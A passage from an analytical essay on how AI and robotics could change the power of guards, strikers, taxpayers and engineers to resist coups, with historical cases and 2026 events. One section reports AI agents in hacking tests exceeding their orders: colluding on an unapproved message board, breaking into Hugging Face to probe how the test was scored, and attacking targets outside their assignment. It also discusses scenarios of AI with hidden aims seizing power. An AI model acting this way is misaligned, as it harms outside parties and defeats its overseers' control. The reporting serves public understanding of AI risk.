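The proposals are meant for democracies, since a dictator would hardly install rules that let his guards refuse him. According to the report, even an elected leader could repeal many of the proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but one person could not undo some of them alone, such as limits that suppliers build into their products. The report adds that people may only think seriously about a coup if they see an easy chance of one. Safeguards would also have to be in place before the capable systems exist, when the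 danger still looks hypothetical.

### Whether machines stay within their orders

The argument so far has assumed that machines do what they are told, which events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

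The same month, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That case is partly a human failure, because people had set the tests up wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute's results are more direct. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain of targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

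OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authority (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These agents went beyond their limits while pursuing the task people had given them, or something close to it, and none changed sides as the Praetorians did. They were also software in hacking tests, where the point is to find a way around obstacles, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an armed robot would misbehave. But a guard that exceeds its orders can be as dangerous to a ruler as one that refuses them. It might fire on a crowd that was already leaving, or on an army unit that had come to help.

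An armed force of robots would need a very low failure rate. If a ruler had 10,000 robots, each carrying out one order a day, and one order in 100,000 led to a serious overreach, there would be one such incident every ten days on average. Human soldiers also commit unauthorised killings, but copies of a single model may all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so many robots could fail at once in a situation that was new to them.

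A deeper objection is that machines can't be loyal. The guards whom Quinlivan describes were bound to their rulers by kinship, money and shared guilt. In 1991, when Kurdish rebels captured a prison in northern Iraq, none of its 300 secret policemen and guards survived, and others like them knew what to expect if Saddam fell. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) makes the related legal argument that the threat of punishment cannot motivate autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as likely to lose control of it as democratic ones. By the same reasoning, a ruler can't bind robot guards to him through reward, fear or marriage. They will obey whoever controls their instructions, and they will have no stake in whether that person is the ruler.

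A ruler might still prefer machines. Religious leaders could call Rifaat's soldiers away, and Alpha's officers had consciences and careers. A machine's obedience depends on its design and on who can change it, and he could try to control both. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, may also improve. OpenAI's tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model, as such tests should. But progress may not be steady, since the newer model in the UK figures did much worse than the older one.

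The danger of a coup remains even if machine guards are unreliable. According to Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, people could unwittingly use AI with hidden aims of its own, and such a coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Ordinary faults could also be enough to cause a disaster. A plotter may need the machines to work for only a few hours, and he may overestimate them. Soldiers and bystanders could then die in an attempt that a human guard, seeing the people outside the building, would have refused to begin.

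## Workers and taxpayers: the general strikes of 1920 and 2021

A small armed force, human or robotic, may be able to seize a capital overnight, but its leader then has to supply and pay for a whole country. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's soldiers took Berlin early one morning without a fight. He gave up four days later because too few Germans would work for him.

### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, so the government ordered the Ehrhardt Brigade to disband. The brigade was one of the *Freikorps*, volunteer units made up largely of servicemen who had returned from the First World War. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, defied the order and joined forces with Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia. On the night of 12 March the brigade marched on the capital. The defence minister asked his generals to stop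 it, but nearly all refused. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled, and on Saturday 13 March about 5,000 soldiers occupied the government district.

Arnold Brecht, an official who had stayed behind in the Chancellery, put all its metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without them. Brecht (1966) recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* that a man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades then asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps. He had already given the press a call for a general strike. He telephoned his brother for advice, and his brother said he was going to fill the bathtub, since he knew from earlier strikes that the water would fail.

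The main trade union federations backed the call that afternoon. According to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), the strike began in Berlin on Sunday and spread across the country on Monday, when 12 million people, about a fifth of the population, stopped work. Trains and trams did not run, and nobody delivered post, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. Berlin's electricity, gas and water also failed, according to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history.

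Kapp also could not pay his mutinous soldiers, because the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to release their wages. Most national and Prussian officials refused his orders. He offered the unions a share in his government, but Carl Legien, who led the largest federation, turned him down. Kapp then threatened to shoot strike leaders and pickets, and in several places his troops did fire on strikers. The strike continued, and Kapp gave up on 17 March, the third day of the nationwide stoppage.

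The unions stayed on strike until 23 March, hoping their success would win them a purge of reactionary officials and the nationalisation of key industries. They settled for a promise that the government would take their demands into account, and Schneider writes that it broke most of its promises. The strike had removed a chancellor within days, but it gave the strikers little control over the government that returned.

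### Who stopped Kapp

Historians disagree about who stopped the coup, partly along political lines. Johannes Erger's 1967 study shaped the West German view that officials stopped it by refusing and delaying, and that the strike alone would have been too weak. East German historians credited the Communist Party. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze, who review this literature in *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik* ("The unity of the workers' movement saved the young republic"), object that the party had too few members to have led the strike. They sympathise with the labour movement themselves, as their title suggests.

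Feldman (1971), in *Big Business and the Kapp Putsch*, attributes Kapp's failure to both the bureaucracy's refusal and the strike, and thinks Erger underrated the strike's political and psychological effect. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers, the senior officials and the shallowness of the venture. He was one of those officials, so he had some reason to rate their role highly.

The order of events helps a little to separate the effect of the strike from that of the officials' refusal to cooperate. Officials were already refusing on Saturday morning, before anyone had gone on strike, so Kapp never had a working administration. The civil servants' federation endorsed the strike only on 16 March, the day before he gave up, though many of its members had already joined. East of the Elbe, many officials went over to him. Rosenberg writes in *The Kapp Putsch and the Working Class* that Kapp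 mainly had the upper hand there, although the strike caused his administration great difficulties. This suggests that, without the officials' refusal, the strike would have hampered him but not dislodged him in five days. The comparison is rough because landowners and army commanders in the east also supported him.

The army's hesitation was partly a result of the strike. Most commanders outside the east neither joined Kapp nor opposed him. In the industrial Ruhr, General von Watter sympathised with the coup, but the strike and the armed workers deterred him from openly joining it, according to a regional study that Czitrich-Stahl and Holze cite. Officers who were waiting to see who would win could see that Kapp had no money, trains or newspapers. Even the chemical industry's employers declared their solidarity with the workers "unconditionally and without reservation", according to Feldman's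 notes.

Some of the refusals that hurt Kapp would not work today. Telephone exchanges stopped needing operators decades ago, and software can draft a decree or pay an army's wages in seconds. But someone with the right credentials still has to authorise the payment, and a central banker can block an account as quickly as a ruler can order a transfer.

### Myanmar's civil disobedience movement

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and other leaders of the party that had won the November 2020 election by a landslide. Within two days doctors and nurses at government hospitals had stopped work. Teachers, railway workers, bank employees, electricity engineers and customs staff followed, in what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. An official of a teachers' federation told Reuters that by May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 of the country's roughly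 430,000 schoolteachers.

Myanmar's strike did at least as much damage as Germany's. Trains stopped, and many state hospitals closed. Containers piled up at Yangon's port because lorry drivers and customs officers stayed away. Most private banks shut their branches for weeks, and people queued from dawn at the few working cash machines. Many households stopped paying their electricity bills and buying state lottery tickets, and drinkers boycotted a beer brewed by an army company. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021.

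The junta survived all this, largely because it did not need the strikers' work to pay its soldiers. Offshore gas, sold mainly to Thailand and China, brought the state more than $1 billion a year in foreign currency and took few workers to produce. The French company Total, which operated one of the main fields, at first kept it running, arguing that a shutdown could cut off Yangon's electricity and expose its staff to forced labour. When Total left in 2022, a Thai company took over. The United States blocked the junta's attempt to withdraw about $1 billion held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, much as the Reichsbank had withheld money from Kapp, but the gas income continued.

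Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in 2023 that the military had imported at least $1 billion worth of arms and related materials since the coup, mostly from Russia and China. The army also had its own businesses. UN investigators reported in 2019 that two military conglomerates owned more than 100, in fields from mining to banking. Many soldiers' families lived in army compounds with their own schools and hospitals. The army's hospitals stayed open when the strike closed the ones that civilians used.

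The junta also responded with violence, killing more than 1,300 people by the end of 2021, according to a Burmese group that counts victims. It arrested doctors and evicted striking railway workers from government housing. Many strikers ran out of savings and went back to work. Others joined an armed resistance that had captured large parts of the country by the end of 2024, though the army kept the biggest cities. In December 2025 and January 2026, the junta held elections that excluded Suu Kyi's party.

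Germany's strikers had to hold out for only a few days, against a coup leader with no income and a brigade that was waiting for its pay. Myanmar's strikers faced a military that had ruled for most of the previous 60 years, and they ran out of money before it did. A strike hurts the strikers and their neighbours from the first day, so its force depends on whether the ruler gets into trouble before they do. Stopping essential services can bring that trouble sooner, but only if the ruler's own supporters use them. Income that the strikers can't cut off lets him hold out longer.

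### A hypothetical strike against automated services

An invented example shows how automation would change this contest. A country's essential supplies depend on ten tasks, such as running power stations, repairing the electricity grid, unloading ships and driving lorries, and each task employs 10,000 people. All ten tasks are needed, so supplies move only as fast as the slowest one. The country can just about cope on half its normal supplies.

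All 100,000 workers go on strike. The ruler has 15,000 loyal substitutes, mostly soldiers, and spreads them over the tasks that machines can't do. The table compares two versions of the strike. In the first, a soldier can replace any worker. In the second, grid repair still requires human specialists, and only 1,000 of them are loyal.

| Tasks done by AI and robots | Workers still needed | Supplies if soldiers can do every remaining task | Supplies if grid repair needs specialists |
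|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 70,000 | 21% | 10% |
| 60% | 40,000 | 38% | 10% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 100% | 10% |

If soldiers can do any striker's job, automation helps the ruler little until most tasks are automated, and then it helps quickly. With six out of ten tasks automated, he can supply only 38% of what the country needs, and he needs seven to reach half. If one task requires specialists, automating all the others doesn't help him. At 90% automation, a strike by 9,000 repairers can do as much damage as a strike by 99,000 workers could before automation.

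A strike by repair workers takes effect more slowly than the table implies, because the lights stay on until something breaks. If 2% of the grid would fail each day without repairs, and the loyal specialists can fix a tenth of the faults, half the grid will be dead after about 38 days. That is much longer than Kapp held power, but too short to train new repairers, because an American line worker's apprenticeship usually lasts three years or more.

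The ruler faces a second deadline when his money runs out. Suppose he spends $1.5 billion a month on soldiers, fuel and imported food, and has $6 billion in reserves. If the strike stops his tax income and leaves him only $500 million a month from gas exports, his reserves last six months, and the grid fails long before then. With gas income of $1.5 billion a month, which is closer to Myanmar's case, he would never run out. He also needs somebody to release the reserves before he can spend them.

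Like the robot operators in the earlier example, the repairers are few enough to organise easily, but also few enough to bribe or frighten. Paying each of the 9,000 repairers $10,000 a month to return would cost $90 million a month, a small part of the ruler's budget. He could also send soldiers to their homes, or give the remaining tenth of supplies to his barracks and let everybody else go without. Automation barely reduces the repairers' leverage over the country, but whether they can use it depends on their courage and on how much the ruler minds a ruined country.

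### Ports, railways, power and food

Real services are much less automated than those in the later rows of the table. Automation has gone furthest at some container ports. After a terminal in Qingdao, in eastern China, opened in 2017, its managers said nine people could do unloading work that had once taken 60. But the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated in 2021 that automated terminals made up only about 4% of the world's container capacity.

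Dockers have used their leverage to keep that share low. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports on the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a large pay rise and a contract until 2030 that restricts full automation.

During the strike against pension reform that began in December 2019, most Paris Metro lines closed or ran only at rush hour. Lines 1 and 14 ran all day because they have no drivers. They were badly overcrowded, since two lines could not carry the passengers of the other fourteen. They also still depended on control-room and maintenance staff, enough of whom worked.

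Trains on closed tracks are easier to automate than road vehicles. The American company Aurora began driverless lorry runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when the United States had about two million heavy lorry drivers. Ukraine's supply robots still need pilots and technicians.

Electricity already needs few workers on a normal day, since a handful of operators can run a power station or a regional grid from a control room. Repairing storm damage takes many more. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, the industry's association counted at least 50,000 workers restoring power, many of them from other states. They cleared fallen trees and replaced poles on roads that were partly washed away. Drones can find a broken line, but no robot does the whole job. Electricity therefore looks much like the last column of the table.

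The food supply depends on all the other services as well as on its own workers. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, yet it still employed about 1.5 million people. Harvesting soft fruit, cutting up carcasses and filling supermarket shelves remain largely manual. A government can ration food and keep stocks of grain, so people would eat for some weeks without much of this labour, though not well.

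*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, notes that advances in robotics lag behind those in AI. If that continues, office workers such as Myanmar's bank clerks and customs officers will be the first to lose their leverage in a general strike, while electricians, drivers and dockers will keep most of theirs.

### Taxes on work

Workers also support a government by paying tax on their wages. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about 49% of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about 35%, compared with 11% from taxes on company profits. Some of the individual income tax came from investments rather than wages. Income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly two-thirds of all tax revenue in Germany and about half in Britain, according to OECD figures.

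China's government relies much less on taxing individuals directly. Personal income tax made up about 8% of its tax revenue in 2024, excluding social insurance contributions, which have a separate budget. Value-added tax raised about 38% and taxes on company profits 23%. Firms pay these taxes with money they earn by selling consumers what workers make, so a general strike would cut this revenue too.

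Employees can rarely refuse to pay income tax, because their employer deducts it before paying them. They can deprive the government of that money only by not working. So the government would escape this pressure if it could collect the same money from machines.

Suppose an American earns $60,000, has no children and claims only the standard deduction. Under the 2024 rules, the federal government collects about $5,200 in income tax and $9,200 in payroll taxes on this salary, or $14,400 in all. If software does the job, the employer saves about $64,600, which is the salary plus its half of the payroll taxes. If the whole saving became profit, either for the employer or for the software company, the government would collect about $13,600 at the 21% federal corporate rate.

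The two sums are close, so in the best case a government might replace most of the tax on a lost job without raising its rates. But companies would spend some of the saving on chips, electricity and buildings, and might pass some on to customers through lower prices. Companies also have many deductions and can report profits in another country. A government that wanted to rely on AI for revenue would probably have to tax companies more, and the companies would resist.

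### From oil states to AI states

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from outside sources such as oil sales, so its ruler can distribute money without first collecting it in taxes. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil income keeps taxes low, which weakens the demand for representation, and that it pays for patronage and security forces.

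In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the idea to AI. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. Like Dean Ball, they start from states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and add that this need led states to educate people and give them rights. In their view, even dictatorships have had to invest in their people, and this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. A government that lived on the profits of AI would have less reason to develop its citizens' skills or listen to them.

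No ruler has to plan this. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, and governments adopt it to save money and match rival states. Trade unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead of union members.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would move the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. A strike by people without jobs would also cost the government nothing, and the government could stop their payments.

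von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, comes to a similar worry from the history of the vote. His review of the literature suggests that elites shared power partly because they needed mass armies, money for wars and educated workers, and he notes that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. He is less sure about education. It took decades to pay off and its benefits were spread widely, so an individual factory owner had little reason to give up power for it.

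### Objections to the oil comparison

Researchers dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Poor autocracies may depend more on oil because they have little else to sell. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harmful effect appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the state controls the money. AI companies are mostly private today, so their profits would resemble oil income before nationalisation more than after it.

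Norway was a democracy with a strong civil service before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. An established democracy might likewise survive an influx of AI income. But this is more reassuring for rich democracies than for other countries, and oil never replaced Norway's workforce. Most Norwegians still have jobs, tax bills and the power to strike, all of which the AI argument assumes people will lose.

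Oil states also depend on the workers who produce the oil. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers struck against the Shah, and within weeks output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. Exports had stopped by the end of the year, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. A few tens of thousands of strikers had cut off the income that was supposed to make him independent of the rest of the population. An AI state would have a similar weak point in its power stations and data centres.

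Oil can be sold abroad, but much of what AI makes needs buyers at home. Household spending makes up about 70% of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most households earn their income by working. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that people who lose power as workers can still have power as consumers, by boycotting companies that help to repress them. A boycott in Myanmar badly hurt the army's beer sales, but the army could still sell gas. Consumers without wages would have less spending to withhold, and Kulveit and colleagues think an economy could gradually turn towards producing for AI systems and their owners.

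The comparison fits much better in the few countries that have large AI companies to tax. Elsewhere, people would lose wages to foreign software, and the government would lose revenue without gaining a new source. Such a state would be poorer and probably weaker, and it would depend more on its remaining taxpayers. Even in countries that have these companies, power may pass to them instead of the ruler. Palladium argues that a basis of political power is already shifting from the people to the firms that make the machines.

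Taxes on wages still fund most governments, and the jobs figures show only the start of a change. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors reported no widespread displacement of workers by AI in the United States, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. Young office workers pay relatively little tax, so the treasury has lost little so far. The loss will grow if the jobs don't come back as these workers get older, when they would have paid the most tax.

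## Engineers, technicians and suppliers who keep the systems running

A ruler who lived on what machines produce would still need people to build, supply and repair the machines. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Gunitsky and Schneier argued that automation moves a ruler's dependence to a small group of engineers whose work he can't judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians".

### The digital praetorians

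The Praetorian Guard could bring down a Roman emperor by deserting him. In June AD 68 one of its commanders persuaded the guardsmen to abandon Nero for Galba, a provincial governor in Spain. Nero woke to find his guards gone, fled the city and killed himself.

Gunitsky and Schneier think engineers could abandon a modern ruler less visibly, because they shape what he sees. They decide what information the system passes on and in what form, which threats it flags, which posts it deletes and which names reach the police. Putin's warnings during the Wagner mutiny came from his security services, but a future ruler's would come from software that sorts intercepted calls, camera feeds and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay an alert by a few hours, and the delay would look like an ordinary fault.

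The danger comes from how hard the work is to check. A minister who doubts a clerk can give the file to another clerk, but only another member of the same small profession would understand a surveillance model's settings well enough to check them.

A ruler whose alerts arrive late still has other sources, such as a governor who can telephone to report an armoured column on the motorway. Late alerts would matter most during a quiet plot, or in the first hours of a coup, when officers are still guessing who will win. This scenario is a prediction, and publicly known cases of engineers deliberately keeping information from their own ruler are hard to find.

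### Russia's technology workers

The two writers cite Russia as evidence that governments already value such people. Technology workers began leaving within days of the invasion in February 2022, and an industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 had gone by late March. The Kremlin offered favours instead of threats. A decree of 2 March let young employees of approved technology firms defer conscription, cut the firms' profit tax to zero until the end of 2024 and subsidised their workers' mortgages. When Putin ordered a partial mobilisation that September, the defence ministry exempted many IT specialists. In December Shadaev, the digital development minister, said that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the industry's workforce, were still abroad, though most of them kept working for Russian companies.

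A surveillance system needs only a few engineers, but a government has reason to give privileges to the whole industry. Gunitsky and Schneier explain that it can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly. Suppose a system needs 50 specialists, and one technology worker in 100 could do the job. A government that can't tell which ones has to keep 5,000 people content.

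The Russian case is weaker evidence of political power. The September exemption also covered staff in banking, telecommunications and the state-approved media, so the government was protecting everyone it thought the wartime economy could not spare. The workers gained better terms without organising, but no say over the war. Emigration deprives the state of an engineer's skill whether or not anyone else leaves, so it doesn't have to run through organisations to work, although Sharp thought refusal did. But emigration also removes the engineers most likely to have refused something later.

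### The Abu Dhabi data centre

Most governments can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so they have to rent it, and some of the people they depend on to run it will be foreigners. The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most in this arrangement. In May 2025 its AI company G42 and five foreign partners announced Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build it and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, using Nvidia's chips and Cisco's network equipment. Oracle's Larry Ellison said it would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced models.

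The ruling family controls the data center through a relative, much as the rulers in Quinlivan's study controlled their guards. G42 answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But the operators are American companies under American law. The Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China, the most obvious alternative supplier, in return for American chips. Their access to advanced chips without individual licences runs only until about April 2027, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

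The Americans also have something to lose, and a company that wants a ruler's money will hesitate before it cuts him off. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published by OpenAI, describes a deal made in close coordination with the US government, under which the Emirates also invests in data centres in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements there in November 2026, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion.

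Gunitsky compares rented AI with the foreign guards that Gulf monarchies have long hired, because an engineer from Texas, like a foreign guard, has no relatives in a rival branch of the ruling family. The comparison fails in one respect, which is how quickly a foreign government can withdraw the help. Erik Prince's Colombian recruits could go home, but the Colombian government couldn't disarm all of them remotely in an afternoon. Washington can do something close to that with AI, and in June 2026 it did so to customers around the world.

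### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it an "is-informed" notice, a letter telling a company that a specific product now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. That included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

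The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. So it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

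Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The government cited national security but did not publish the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). So the customers had no warning, no text to study and nobody of their own to appeal to.

Washington was not trying to punish a foreign ruler, but such a rule counts almost every official of every other government as a foreign person. A ministry that had moved its casework to Fable 5 would have lost access over a weekend and gone without it for 18 days. The damage would probably have been modest, since the order covered only two new models and the ministry could have switched to an older one or to another company. An order to all American suppliers at once would do much more damage.

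Governments can protect themselves with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no foreign authority can switch off a downloaded copy. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published a family of these models, called Falcon, since 2023. Open-weight models usually perform worse than the best commercial ones, and a government that runs its own needs chips and skilled engineers. Washington would no longer control the model, but the government would depend more on engineers at home.

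### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026 the US supplier Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon replied that laws and military policies already dealt with both, so the restrictions were unnecessary.

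When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for adversaries such as Chinese companies. It served as the legal basis for a plan to cut all government ties with the company. Anthropic sued, and the case has gone back and forth since:

- In March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the label for the time being. The government was free to stop using Claude, she said, but it seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the company's right to free speech, DW reported.
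- In April an appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend a Pentagon declaration while it heard a separate case, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
- In late August a judge ruled for Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case, which concerns a designation under a different statute, was still open.
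- In early September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The second designation may explain how he could say so after losing in court.

The Pentagon lost one supplier through the refusal. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Quisling had no substitutes for Norway's teachers, whereas the Pentagon could choose among several companies. A supplier's limits bind a government only if the other capable suppliers insist on them too, or if switching products takes longer than the government can wait.

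In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let its contract lapse, but the programme continued with other companies.

Courts at least partly protected Anthropic from punishment, but nobody made the Pentagon accept its conditions. In a dictatorship, no court would have protected the company, and it very likely could not have set conditions at all. The dispute also shows how few people may make such a decision. Each soldier ordered to shoot has to decide whether to obey, whereas a company's executives decide once for every copy of the model, and their successors can reverse the decision.

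### Chips, power, cooling, cables and repairs

AI also needs physical upkeep, most of it done by people who never see the software. The table lists the main kinds of work involved, with rough estimates of how soon a government would notice if the workers stopped.

| Link | What machines already do | What people still do | When a stoppage would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry wafers between tools inside the factories | Design chips, tune and service the tools, install servers | After months or years, since existing chips keep working |
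| Power | Balance supply and demand | Run plants, repair lines and generators | At the first serious fault, once backup fuel runs out |
| Cooling | Adjust pumps and temperatures | Replace pumps, fix leaks, treat water | Within minutes of a failure that has no backup |
| Networks | Send traffic round a broken link | Splice cables, replace switches | Within hours or weeks, depending on spare routes |
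| Server repair | Detect faults and move work elsewhere | Swap chips, memory and cables | Over weeks or months |

No link in the supply chain has robots that could replace its workers. Robots patrol some data centres and read temperatures, and researchers have built prototype robots that handle network connectors. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces in the world, but the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, still employs tens of thousands of people. TSMC's most important machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, whose engineers help service them.

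Cooling failures leave the least time for repairs. One cabinet of the Nvidia systems meant for Abu Dhabi draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 100 American homes use on average, and nearly all of it turns into heat. If the coolant stops flowing, the servers have to shut down almost at once. Operators therefore install spare pumps in case one fails, but the spares don't protect against months without maintenance.

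Server repair can wait longer. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 chips in 2,048 servers. Unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times, about once every three hours, and most came from hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to make major interventions only three times. If each failure had permanently disabled a different server and nobody had repaired any, the cluster would have lost a fifth of its servers in 54 days. The real loss would be smaller, because a restart fixes some faults. A ruler could therefore probably keep the systems running through a technicians' strike of several weeks, provided the power and cooling kept working.

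War damage is harder to repair. Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, the Straits Times reported. An Iranian military video in April named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials have since been revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus around it, and now favour sites spread across the country, some underground, with air defences and duplicate power and cooling. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that work on the first phase never stopped and that its first 200 megawatts were almost finished.

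Dispersing the machines protects them from missiles but requires more staff, because each site needs its own grid connection, generators and cooling. At full load the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centres in the Emirates did in 2025, according to The National, and the full campus would use the equivalent of about a quarter of the country's present consumption. New solar and gas plants will supply some of this electricity, and the state has to find crews for them too.

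### Whether AI could maintain itself

Gunitsky says a prominent AI researcher told him that the systems would soon run themselves. If that is right, the digital praetorians are only temporary. The best evidence for the prediction comes from AI companies' reports of how much of their own work AI now does.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers only writing code, and engineers also spend time deciding what to build and checking the result. If a team spends 30 of every 100 working hours writing code, handing over 80% of the writing saves 24 hours, so most of the team's work remains.

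In a September post, Anthropic gives a stricter measure, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still does this work under human supervision. The level is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, but the rise within six months is too steep to dismiss.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

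Outsiders have made few checks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Keeping a ruler's systems running takes much more engineering than research. Installing updates, restoring a failed database and retraining a filter on new slang are closer to the tasks AI already does well than to inventing the next model. The software side of upkeep could therefore come to need very few people before AI research does. But automation could be slower in a provincial police force, which may have 20 old databases that nobody has documented, than at AI companies, which have tidy code and some of the world's best engineers to supervise the agents.

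Someone also has to notice when the maintenance goes wrong. The agents that broke out of their tests in July exceeded their orders while staff at other companies were watching for intruders. If an agent ran a police database and no engineers were left, a ruler might learn of a problem only from its effects. He could have a second AI inspect the first, but he would then have to trust whoever supplied the second.

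Full automation would therefore make the ruler independent only if he controlled the developer. Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Gunitsky and Schneier describe engineers who can desert the ruler, whereas Forethought describes an employer who can do without the engineers and become his rival. Even then, software would not do physical repairs, such as fixing a burst pipe in a cooling plant.

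### Whether a small group is easier to control

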